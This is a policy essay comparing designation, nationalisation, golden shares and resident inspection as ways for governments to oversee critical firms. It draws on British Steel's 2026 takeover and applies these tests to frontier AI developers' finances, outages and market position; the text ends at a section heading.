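Christina Parajon Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council, said that "the bar for designation is set very high," according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Travis Hill, who chairs the FDIC, argued that the effects of distress at very different companies are so hard to forecast that designation becomes a way of "picking winners and losers". Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wants Congress to abolish the designation power.

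After 2012, critics complained that designated companies paid for extra safeguards while competitors sold the same products without them. This is a good argument for starting with activities, because a rule for an activity covers everyone who does it. But a company becomes insolvent as a whole. AIG ran into trouble in 2008 through both credit derivatives and securities lending, and officials who studied each market separately could have missed that one company was badly exposed in both.

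The changes in guidance had less practical effect than the arguments about them suggest. American Banker reports that the Council has not designated any company for more than a decade, even in the years after 2023, when the bar was lower. Four companies have left designation. GE Capital's release clearly followed a fall in its risk, and AIG's did in part. Prudential was larger when it left than when it was designated. MetLife won its court case because of flaws in the Council's reasoning, and a new administration then dropped the appeal. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the record fits the critics' fear that a threshold based on judgment changes with whoever holds office.

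Requiring officials to consult the public before they change the method slows these swings but does not stop them. In 2019 the Council promised to give the public notice and a chance to comment before amending its guidance, but this did not prevent it from reversing the guidance four years later. The 2026 proposal would apply the same requirement to changes in its methods.

An AI version would face the same pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge, and thezvi worries that if that person had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the bill would also stop states from acting. Lawmakers could give the official less to decide by writing the scoring formula and the entry and exit levels into the law, leaving data collection to a statistical agency, and making designation automatic unless the official published reasons for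 an exception. Anthropic proposes a similar balance for its own thresholds, with a yearly review and limits on officials' discretion that courts could enforce.

Such a system would still need revision when the formula went out of date, and a new government could use the revision to help its friends. But it would have to change the formula for every company at once, in public, instead of voting to release a single company. Under an automatic exit rule, Prudential could have left in 2018 only if its score had fallen or the Council had published its reasons for overriding the score.

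## What ownership adds to oversight

Once a government has identified a firm whose failure would hurt outsiders, it still has to choose between supervising the firm and buying it. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out the standard way of comparing the two in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A government can require a private prison to keep a certain number of guards on each shift, but it cannot specify how to handle every riot. The owner decides whatever the contract does not cover. A regulator's rules have gaps too, so a government that buys a company gains the power to decide what they leave out.

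In their model, a manager can put effort into two kinds of idea. One cuts costs but may lower quality in ways the contract does not mention. The other improves quality. A private contractor can cut costs without approval and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, he has to negotiate with the government, and by assumption they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of idea. He also earns less from them, because the government owns the service and could carry out some of his ideas without him.

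Suppose a company dispatches a region's ambulances. Its manager could save £1 million by testing the software less. Planning the change would take effort he values at £200,000, and the resulting mistakes would do patients £3 million of harm. He could also spend £1.5 million on a better routing system worth £4 million to patients.

A private contractor would make the cut and introduce the routing system. He would earn £800,000 from the cut and £500,000 from the routing system, which is half of its £4 million benefit minus his £1.5 million costs. A public manager would do neither. The government would refuse the cut, and if it could get half the benefit of the routing system without him, he could bargain only over the other £2 million. His £1 million share would not cover his costs.

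| | Private contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| Less testing | Goes ahead, and society loses £2.2 million | Government refuses |
| Better routing | Goes ahead, and society gains £2.5 million | Not worth his effort |
| Overall | Gain of £0.3 million | No change |

If the mistakes cost patients £5 million instead, private ownership would leave society £1.7 million worse off, so public ownership would be the better choice. The example assumes that the government learns about a contractor's cut too late. In the published model, the government could pay the contractor to drop a harmful plan that it knew about.

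If an inspector spotted the cut in time and stopped it, patients would get the routing system without the mistakes, which is a better result than either owner would produce alone. Ownership therefore adds most where inspectors cannot detect a harmful saving or cannot define it well enough to forbid it.

The argument also assumes that the government cares about patients. A government short of money might cut the testing itself. Hart and his colleagues accept that public provision works badly where politicians hand out jobs as favours. They think private firms are better suited to developing weapons, where new ideas matter a lot, and the state is better suited to running the armed forces.

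### How public and private firms compare

William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the research on privatisation in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that private companies are usually more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. But governments choose which companies to sell and may begin with the healthiest, which would make private ownership look better than it is. Profit is also a poor measure when the worry is that a company makes money by neglecting something its customers cannot see.

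Private firms have a smaller advantage in local services. Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner (2010) combined studies of water supply and rubbish collection and found no consistent cost saving from private operation.

Argentina's experience with water counts against a simple preference for public ownership. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Ernesto Schargrodsky found in *Water for Life* (2005) that child deaths fell by about 8% in areas that privatised their water in the 1990s, and by much more in the poorest areas. The private operators replaced badly run public companies and connected more homes. A contract can require new connections because they are easy to count, unlike the upkeep of buried pipes.

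Prisons fit the theory better. Mississippi paid private prisons a daily fee for each prisoner. Anita Mukherjee (2021) found that inmates in these prisons served about 90 days longer than similar inmates in public prisons. Private prisons recorded more conduct violations, which can delay release. The extra days cost the state about half of what it saved by using private prisons.

Catherine Hausman (2014) studied American nuclear reactors, about half of which passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that could keep more of the profit from running them well. Safety did not get worse, and by some measures it improved. Most of the reactors were privately owned before and after, so this is evidence about the profit motive, not public ownership. Federal inspectors are stationed at every American nuclear plant, so the result is also encouraging about close oversight. But serious accidents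 are too rare to measure, so the study relied on lesser incidents.

### Taking over British Steel

The British government controlled British Steel for 15 months before taking ownership. The company's Scunthorpe works has Britain's only two working blast furnaces, which are the country's only source of primary steel, made from iron ore instead of scrap. The Chinese company Jingye had bought British Steel for £70 million in 2020, after the business collapsed under its previous owner, and promised to invest £1.2 billion over ten years. By spring 2025 the works was losing £700,000 a day, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*.

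In April 2025 ministers recalled Parliament to pass emergency powers that let them direct British Steel while Jingye still owned it. The UK Government's *Government acts to save British steel production* justified the powers by citing jobs, national security and supply chains. By May 2026 ministers had put £484 million into keeping the company running.

Emergency control kept the furnaces lit but was a poor basis for modernising them, because Jingye still owned the company. If the government had spent £1 billion on new furnaces and raised the company's value by £700 million, Jingye would have owned that gain unless it had first agreed to give it up. Ministers tried to negotiate a sale but concluded that no deal on offer would give taxpayers acceptable value, according to the UK Government's *New legislation gives Government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*.

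The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 lets the Business Secretary take over a steel company if he "considers it necessary" in the public interest. The Act names three considerations: defence and national security, critical infrastructure, and the economy of the UK or any part of it. All three concern consequences, and the Act has no size threshold. But the list is illustrative, as Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026) explains, so a minister can rely on another public interest.

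Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP, asked how small a "part" of the country could be. Closing any steel plant hurts the town around it, so under this wording almost any owner who closed one might face nationalisation. He also complained that a firm with 1% of its business in steel could fall within the law (Hansard, 2026). Chris McDonald, the industry minister, replied that such firms were unlikely to exist on any scale. He rejected a closed list of reasons for intervention because a good case might fall outside it.

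Opposition MPs tried to constrain that judgment with three amendments, which would have required ministers to publish their criteria, obtain an independent assessment and show that a takeover was value for money. None came to a vote, according to Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026-27* (2026). MPs voted down a value-for-money condition on financial aid and a £2.5 billion cap. They also rejected, by 266 votes to 81, a proposal to stop ministers extending the takeover powers beyond two years, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026).

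Conservative peers proposed the published criteria again, according to UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved on Report*. The 18 Lords amendments that the government accepted did less. According to Westminster Brief, they require ministers to consider the likely costs and allow the powers to be extended by only two years at a time. A minister who has considered the costs may still go ahead, however high they are. In the MetLife case, an American judge could hold officials to a method they had published, but a British judge would have much less to hold ministers to.

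The bill passed Parliament and received royal assent on 15 July 2026. McDonald signed the transfer regulations that day, and the state took ownership of the business on 16 July. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), a minister apologised that the regulations had taken effect before MPs saw them, citing commercial and diplomatic sensitivities and the need to make the transfer outside working hours.

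The government took the company's property, as the title of the regulations in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* indicates, though the Act also allowed it to take the shares. Taking property lets a government choose which assets and debts to acquire and leave the rest with the old company. The Act also lets ministers remove directors, keep existing contracts in force and stop suppliers from withdrawing for up to seven business days. McDonald said the government had modelled the law on the Banking Act 2009, which Britain uses for failing banks.

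An independent valuer will decide whether Jingye gets any money, and must take account of environmental and safety liabilities. The minister told MPs that the amount "could be nil". The Department for Business and Trade promised the detailed rules for autumn in *Government brings British Steel into public ownership to protect UK steelmaking*. *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that Jingye demanded compensation for all its losses under international law.

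The business lobby CBI (2026) called the takeover a "necessary outcome of last resort". It is harder to say where such takeovers should stop. During the earlier emergency, City AM's *After British Steel, what else will the government nab for national security?* criticised ministers for lacking consistent principles to distinguish this case from others, such as the Port Talbot steelworks or the shipbuilder Harland and Wolff.

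In September 2026 the government said it would also seek to buy Speciality Steel UK, which had been in liquidation for a year. The company has made steel for landing gear and munitions, and its sites support over 1,300 jobs, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Government moves to acquire Speciality Steel UK*. Ministers expected the purchase to cost about £350 million. The Norwegian firm Blastr said it had a fully funded bid that would cost taxpayers nothing, but ministers doubted its financing, according to LBC's *Government to take over Speciality Steel UK*.

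Because production had already been paused for months, ministers could have asked aircraft and weapons makers how they had managed without the company's steel. If those customers had easily found other suppliers, the case for a takeover would rest on jobs and possible future uses of the sites, and spending the £350 million on retraining or redevelopment might achieve more.

### Nationalisation as the fourth step

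The law scholars Parry and Sahin (2026), in *Nationalisation as a Response to Failing Public Service Providers*, would make public ownership the last of four steps:

1. Regulators intervene more firmly before the company fails.
2. The company restructures its debts while it can still trade.
3. If that fails, it goes through ordinary insolvency.
4. If no private solution works, the state nationalises it and pays owners and lenders only what they would have received in insolvency.

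The fourth step matters because of investment treaties, in which two countries promise to compensate each other's investors, usually at market value, if the state takes their property. Parry and Sahin examine Thames Water, which supplies 16 million people and has £18.7 billion of debt. In March 2026 a group of its creditors proposed a rescue that would write off 30% of the safer debt, all the riskier debt and all the shares. Foreign investors, who own roughly three quarters of the shares, would get nothing under this plan, but some could claim market value if the government nationalised the company.

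Shares in an insolvent company can still have a market price. Suppose a company has assets worth £15 billion and debts of £20 billion. Its shareholders would receive nothing in insolvency, but investors might pay £300 million for the shares in the hope of a recovery or a public rescue. A government that paid that price would be compensating shareholders partly for the chance that it would rescue them.

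Insolvency pricing is dangerous partly because the state often influences whether a company becomes insolvent. A water regulator that refused to let prices rise could push a company into insolvency, and ministers could then take it for nothing. Investors who feared this would demand higher returns beforehand. The valuer would therefore have to judge whether the company would have failed under reasonable regulation, which is much harder than estimating what its assets would fetch.

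British Steel had already been through the third step, since Jingye bought it after an insolvency. McDonald argued that the earlier rescue failed because it changed the owner without improving the business or attracting investment. Insolvency determines who bears past losses, but neither it nor nationalisation can make a high-cost steelworks profitable. The new state-owned company still had to find cheaper energy and pay for new furnaces.

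Insolvency pricing does not apply to a healthy company. If a developer worth $1 trillion had trained a dangerous model, the state would probably owe close to $1 trillion to nationalise it. A legal power to halt the model would cost far less.

### Owning part of a company

A minority stake usually costs less than a takeover and gives a government much less control. In the Intel deal, the US government took shares in exchange for grants and payments it had already promised. It accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, which makes it largely a passive investor. It also received the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories. Because that purchase would dilute the other shareholders, the clause discourages Intel from selling the factories, but it does nothing to make Intel run them well.

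At U.S. Steel, a single share gives the government power over company decisions. In June 2025 President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company on condition that the government received a golden share. The share lets him veto specified decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad and closing some plants before agreed dates. That September the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its works in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay about 800 workers there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto, the Wall Street Journal reported, and it dropped the plan.

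The golden share worked there because anyone can see that a plant has stopped. For the same reason, a statute or an ordinary contract could have forbidden the closure. The share adds discretion, since the president can veto one closure and allow another. It would not help him notice managers skimping on maintenance, the kind of hidden saving that Hart and his colleagues thought public ownership was most useful for preventing.

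Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A public fund with half the votes could block any ordinary shareholder resolution, and with one more vote it could pass one. The fund would have less influence in a company whose founders held shares with extra votes, unless the law gave the public's shares the same rights. The government would gain little power from the 5% stake alone that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it, even if the stake came with votes.

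Mixed ownership also has a poor record. Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining's *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (1989) compared the largest industrial companies outside the United States. Those with both state and private shareholders did no better than fully state-owned ones, and often did worse. The study is old and covers manufacturers and mining firms, but the likely reason still applies. Private shareholders want profit, politicians also want jobs or national prestige, and managers can play one group off against the other.

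### When the state is owner, customer and regulator

A state that owns shares also has a reason to want their price to rise. Suppose delaying a new AI model would cost its developer $40 billion in market value, while releasing it at once would cause $100 billion of expected damage to outsiders. A regulator who counted both losses would order the delay. A public fund that owned half the company and had to pay dividends to citizens would lose $20 billion from the delay, and its managers might lobby against the regulator.

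The British government now has several such interests in steel. It owns the Scunthorpe works, where the state-owned rail network buys most of its rails, and it also sets the tariffs. In July 2026 it halved the amount of steel that companies may import tariff-free, and MPs reported that imports above the quota would face a 50% tariff. One MP told the Commons that the digger maker JCB cannot get all the grades and sizes it needs from British mills, so tariffs may cost it millions.

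Ministers introduced the trade measures to protect the whole industry from subsidised imports. But a tariff also makes imported steel a worse substitute for British Steel's products, which makes the company more important under a consequence-based test. A government that owns the company and sets trade policy can therefore strengthen the case for its own ownership. Conservatives proposed a ban on giving nationalised steelmakers an unfair advantage over private ones, but it never reached a vote in the Commons. In the Lords, the party's spokesmen proposed the same ban, along with an exemption from two carbon charges for nationalised steelmakers.

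American evidence suggests that governments enforce the law less strictly against government-owned facilities. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities under federal clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. A fine on a town's water company comes out of the town's budget, so it punishes the residents the law protects.

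Governments can reduce the conflict by giving the roles to different agencies. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974 and gave safety to a separate body. Separation is less effective when one cabinet oversees both agencies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms for military use arose when the government was only a customer and a regulator. As a shareholder, it could also have pressed the company's board to give way.

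### Inspectors inside a private company

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, want close oversight without ownership. They cite bank supervision as a model, in which examiners work inside the company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest American banks throughout the year. They read internal reports, question managers and can order changes before a problem becomes public.

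Inspectors inside an AI developer could see whether it had shortened its safety tests or ignored a warning from its own researchers. An outside regulator might learn this only after an accident. If inspectors can detect such hidden cost-cutting, the state has less reason to own the company.

There is good evidence that closer supervision works in banking. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the supervisors' time, even when they are no bigger than mid-sized banks in another district. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used this difference to study the effect of supervision, and found that the closely watched banks made safer loans without lower profitability or slower growth.

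But inspectors also have to act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not pushed hard enough. An AI law could set deadlines in advance, for example by barring a developer from releasing new models until it had fixed any serious fault more than 90 days old. Supervisors would then have to justify leniency rather than action.

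Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours a self-regulatory body. The American model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Such a body could pay salaries close to the industry's own, which matters when the government struggles to hire people who understand frontier models. But the companies it judged would also fund it, and large members might write rules that small rivals could not afford to follow. Federal approval of the rules and outsiders on the board would reduce the risk of capture.

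The nuclear industry's self-regulation has an advantage that may not carry over to AI. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its inspectors grade every plant. Operators take the grades seriously partly because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI companies might feel the same after a catastrophe, but until then a developer could gain customers from a rival's mistakes.

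| What a government wants to do | Resident inspectors | Golden share | Minority stake | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See unpublished safety tests | Yes | No, unless agreed | Usually not | Yes |
| Halt a dangerous product | If the law allows it | Only if listed | No | Yes |
| Keep a plant open | Rarely | If listed | No | Yes |
| Gain from its own investment | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Avoid the company's losses | Yes | Yes | In part | No |

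Inspectors with legal powers can do most of what an owner can about harmful operation. Public ownership has a clearer advantage when a company needs large investment that no private owner will make, as at Scunthorpe.

### What a state would own if the researchers left

Employees can leave no matter who owns the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had full legal authority to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in his job within five days. A government that took over the company would have had the same authority, but employees could also have threatened to leave.

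Oliver Hart and John Moore explained in 1990 why ownership gives more power over workers in some businesses than in others. An owner can deny workers the use of its assets, so those who need a particular machine have a strong reason to cooperate. The Scunthorpe steelworks supports around 2,700 jobs, according to Majid's *British Steel is now owned by the public*, and is the only British works with a blast furnace. AI researchers need enormous amounts of computing power, but several rival companies can provide it, so owning one of those companies gives less power over them.

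British law keeps staff contracts in force when a steelworks is nationalised, so the state does not have to rehire everyone, but staff can still resign. California, where many AI researchers live, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor.

After a mass resignation, the government would still have the model's weights, the code, the customer contracts and any data centres the company owned. How useful these would be depends on why it took over. To stop a dangerous model, it would need only to control the weights and switch off the computers. To keep a hospital's AI service running for six months, it would need enough engineers to operate a finished model, which takes far fewer people than developing a new one. But it could not keep developing frontier models, because the people who could build them would be working elsewhere.

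The theory of Hart, Shleifer and Vishny suggests that a government could persuade researchers to stay by letting them bargain for part of the gain from their ideas. A public employee earns little from a new idea when the government can use it without him. If nobody else can make the idea work, he can bargain for half the gain, as much as a private contractor would get. Star researchers may be able to bargain this way, but only if the government is free to pay them accordingly. The civil service pay scales that Schneier and Sanders propose for a public laboratory would prevent such payments. Even a contractor-run laboratory might not be able to match the shares that private developers offer.

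A takeover could also spread dangerous knowledge. If 200 researchers left a careful developer because they did not want to work for the government, some might take what they knew about building powerful models to companies with weaker safeguards. Resident inspectors would be less likely to cause such departures, because employees would keep the same employer and their shares.

The British government could transfer the steelworks to public ownership overnight because nobody could remove the blast furnaces. A surprise takeover of an AI developer would give officials no chance to win over the researchers, but months of negotiation would give a disloyal employee time to copy the model's weights.

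## Frontier AI developers measured against each test

Anthropic is the easiest frontier AI developer to examine, because it had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so outsiders have to piece together its finances from announced deals and press reports.

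### Insolvency and who would lose money

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, about one and a half times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

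The total makes Anthropic look closer to insolvency than it is. The payments stretch to 2045, and the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Some contracts are also easy to leave. Either side could end Anthropic's May 2026 computing deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Other commitments are much stricter. An earlier, confidential prospectus put the spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, and Anthropic would have owed about 80% of it whether or not it used the computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The company can afford these commitments if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but a few years of flat sales would be dangerous.

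One recent deal shows who would lose money if Anthropic stopped paying its bills. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company with $63 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The company will buy chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of the money is senior debt, which is repaid first. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom has agreed to make up the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

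If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $63 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $25.7 billion, bringing the total recovered to $45.7 billion. The senior lenders would be repaid in full. The lenders behind them, including Blackstone, would lose about $17.3 billion of their $19.5 billion.

The resale price could easily be that low. The chips are Google's specialised design, which fewer companies can use than Nvidia's, and a slump that bankrupted Anthropic would probably force other developers to sell chips at the same time. Broadcom could owe about $43 billion on this deal and up to $29 billion on an earlier one. Anthropic may also pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of its lease bills in notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could lose on both the notes and the guarantees. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School thinks such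 guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, UA.News reports.

OpenAI's suppliers are exposed too. Myers West told a Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that OpenAI had signed deals worth more than $1 trillion. They include $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Many of these suppliers have similar deals with one another.

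In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali (2026) of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator thinks that losses in the AI industry could spread as they did in 2008. He distinguishes a burst bubble, which would mostly hurt technology companies and their shareholders, from an economy-wide crash, which he fears because the industry is so large and its financing so hard to follow. Seven technology companies make up 35% of the American stock market. Large AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other, so trouble at one can quickly reach the rest. Private credit firms such as Blackstone lend money that comes partly from pension funds and life insurers, whose customers may not know that they have lent to an AI company. If these investors took heavy losses, banks and funds would lend less to ordinary businesses, which would then lay off staff.

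The argument from economic damage applies better to the industry than to any one developer. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a bust like the dot-com crash could wipe out more than $20 trillion of household wealth, but most of that loss would come from a general fall in share prices. A developer's bankruptcy might set off the fall, but no supervisor of that developer could stop it. He also cites a figure attributing over 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related investment. That overstates how much growth depended on AI, because America imports much of the equipment and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP.

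Financial supervisors can deal with much of the risk created by dependence on one developer without having any power over that developer. They could limit how much a bank or insurer lends against guarantees from any one company, or require private credit funds to disclose how much they have lent to companies that depend on Anthropic's payments.

### Whether the service would stop

Anthropic's insolvency would probably hurt its investors more than its customers. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept about 66 cents of every dollar after also paying for partner fees and marketing. At least two thirds of its computing bill went on training, research and its own use of Claude.

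A bankrupt Anthropic could stop training new models and keep selling its existing ones. American bankruptcy law generally lets a company abandon contracts it cannot afford, leaving suppliers with a claim for damages. If Anthropic lost half its revenue and the costs of serving and selling its models fell in proportion, it would still have about $5 billion left every six months for staff and other bills. Amazon and Google would have a reason to help because they own shares in Anthropic and resell Claude, although both also compete with it.

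In an orderly bankruptcy, the models would fall behind rivals' within months, and customers who wanted the newest abilities would leave. Hospitals and banks would have time to move, which is most of what they need. OpenAI's customers might fare worse, since the company has very many free users and has not published comparable accounts.

A supplier's bankruptcy could harm users more than the developer's own. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, report Anthropic's warning that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips. If suppliers lost that financing, computing capacity that Anthropic had already contracted for could arrive late, cost more or never arrive, and a solvent developer might then have to ration its service.

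### Interruptions in the second half of 2026

Four outages allow a rough comparison between losing an AI model and losing a cloud or office software provider. Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* and NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) cover the two Claude outages, both drawing on Anthropic's status page. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* and Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) cover the other two.

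| Date | Service | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Claude | 3 hours 24 minutes | Chatbot, coding tool and the connection that other companies' software uses |
| 29 September | Claude | About 2 hours | Anthropic reported a significant disruption |
| 20 October | Google Cloud, London | About 8 hours | Card payments at the online bank Revolut, some bank logins, video links for court hearings |
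| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Over 24 hours | Email and office software in at least 74 countries, with effects on hospitals, courts and airlines |

Google's failure began with what the company called a "power event" in one of its three London zones. British regulators have asked Google for more information because it is a critical third party in Britain.

Microsoft's outage did the most damage. Staff in Britain's ambulance and health services struggled to send patient data, Scottish courts postponed trials, and New York suspended evictions because officials' software was down, according to Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026). A research institute in Michigan estimated the losses at nearly $7 billion. The outage came from a fault that followed an upgrade to the network's capacity. Like the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, it happened at a healthy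 company doing routine maintenance.

The Claude outages look small by comparison. Downdetector, a website that counts users' complaints, received just over 1,300 American reports in August, compared with a peak of nearly 130,000 from 74 countries during Microsoft's outage. Complaints are a poor measure of harm, because a hospital that loses a vital system may not report it there. But more than half of the Indian reports in August were about Claude's coding tool, and a programmer who cannot use it for three hours loses a morning's work. Anthropic's separate government version kept running throughout, so a developer can isolate some customers from a fault that affects the rest.

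European supervisors expect AI outages to matter more in future. On 2 December Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies would probably meet the criteria for the list of critical providers in future. He gave no date, but said the companies were interested in joining. Francesco Mazzaferro, head of the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, said they would become eligible as financial firms used the technology more widely. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". All three were describing future dependence, which is consistent with the modest effects of the outages so far.

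### Who could manage without AI

The best evidence on how many critical services use AI is two years old and mixes very different products. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in November 2024, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI but rated only 16% of their uses as highly important to the business. American federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024 and identified 227 of them that could affect people's rights or safety.

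About 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient-record systems in 2024, for instance to flag patients who might deteriorate. Most got it from the company that supplies their record system. That company is the supplier to worry about for these hospitals, but a list of frontier AI developers would leave it out.

None of these figures shows how many organisations could carry on if their AI supplier stopped. A supervisor could find out more quickly by starting with the largest customers. According to Hindustan Times, about 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, and nearly 12,000 spend at least $100,000, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The supervisor could ask the 250 what would stop if Claude went offline for an hour, a day or a month, and when they last tried working without it.

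During the Microsoft outage, financial firms that normally check trades by email switched to the telephone, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026). Settlement staff had extra work, but the trades could go on. The equivalent fallback for an AI system that reads scans or approves loans is staff who still know how to do the job, so an organisation loses that fallback if it lets them go.

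A second AI supplier is the other obvious fallback, but it can fail for the same reason as the first. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA's British business, asked after the Google outage how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure. A bank that runs Claude through Google's cloud has several possible backups:

- Claude through Amazon's cloud would survive a power failure at Google, but not a fault in Claude or a government order to withdraw it.
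- Google's own model, in the same data centre, would survive a fault in Claude, but not the power failure.
- A different developer's model on a different cloud would survive both. It is also the most work to set up, because the bank has to test a second model and connect its data to a second cloud.

The backup supplier also needs spare computing capacity. Anthropic said in its prospectus that customers regularly want more computing power than it has, so it could not quickly absorb a large rival's customers. If four developers each served a quarter of the market and each had room for 10% more work, the other three could take on only 30% of a failed developer's load.

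Developers could free up far more computing capacity by pausing research. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, and the company says it treats its computers as a single pool for all purposes. If it moved half of its research computing to customers for a few days, it could in principle more than double its capacity to serve them. Some research machines would be unsuitable for this, and a developer would not volunteer to delay its next model to rescue a competitor's customers. A supervisor could require designated developers to shift research computing in an emergency and to practise doing so once a year.

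### Whether AI models have become commodities

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If suppliers passed on the whole saving, a task that costs a hospital £130,000 this year would cost £10,000 next year and less than £800 the year after. Keeping a spare model ready would also become much cheaper.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that AI models have already become commodities. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese developer released as a free download in January 2025. It matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure is misleadingly low because it covers only the final training run of the underlying model, not the earlier research. Still, DeepSeek took only months to match o1. In October 2025 Epoch estimated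 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its products are not commodities, since commodity sellers usually earn little above their costs. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

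The price of a given AI ability falls quickly, but many customers pay extra for the newest models. A hospital that needs help drafting letters can choose among many suppliers, while a company that wants the best available AI programming tool has far fewer options. Dangerous hacking abilities also tend to appear first in the newest closed models.

Part of Anthropic's margin may come from the shortage of computing power rather than the quality of its models, since even makers of identical goods can charge high prices when demand exceeds supply. If so, its margin should shrink as new data centres open. Customers are also becoming more careful about cost. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said the spending was getting harder to justify, according to Myers West.

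Having many possible suppliers is of limited use to customers who rarely switch. A company that changes models has to rewrite its prompts, retest the results and, in a hospital or bank, get the new version approved. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies' AI decision-makers in 2025 and found that 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier.

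Falling prices can even discourage switching. If a hospital pays £130,000 a year and a rival offers the same thing for 20% less, moving saves £26,000 a year. Once all prices have fallen 13-fold, the same move saves £2,000, which is too little for a manager to spend weeks on new tests. The hospital could end up with no experience of using any other supplier, but a regulator who counted the dozens available would think it was safe.

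A supplier cannot withdraw a model that the user has downloaded, but a copy running in the affected part of Google's London data centres would still have stopped on 20 October.

### The developer or its cloud supplier

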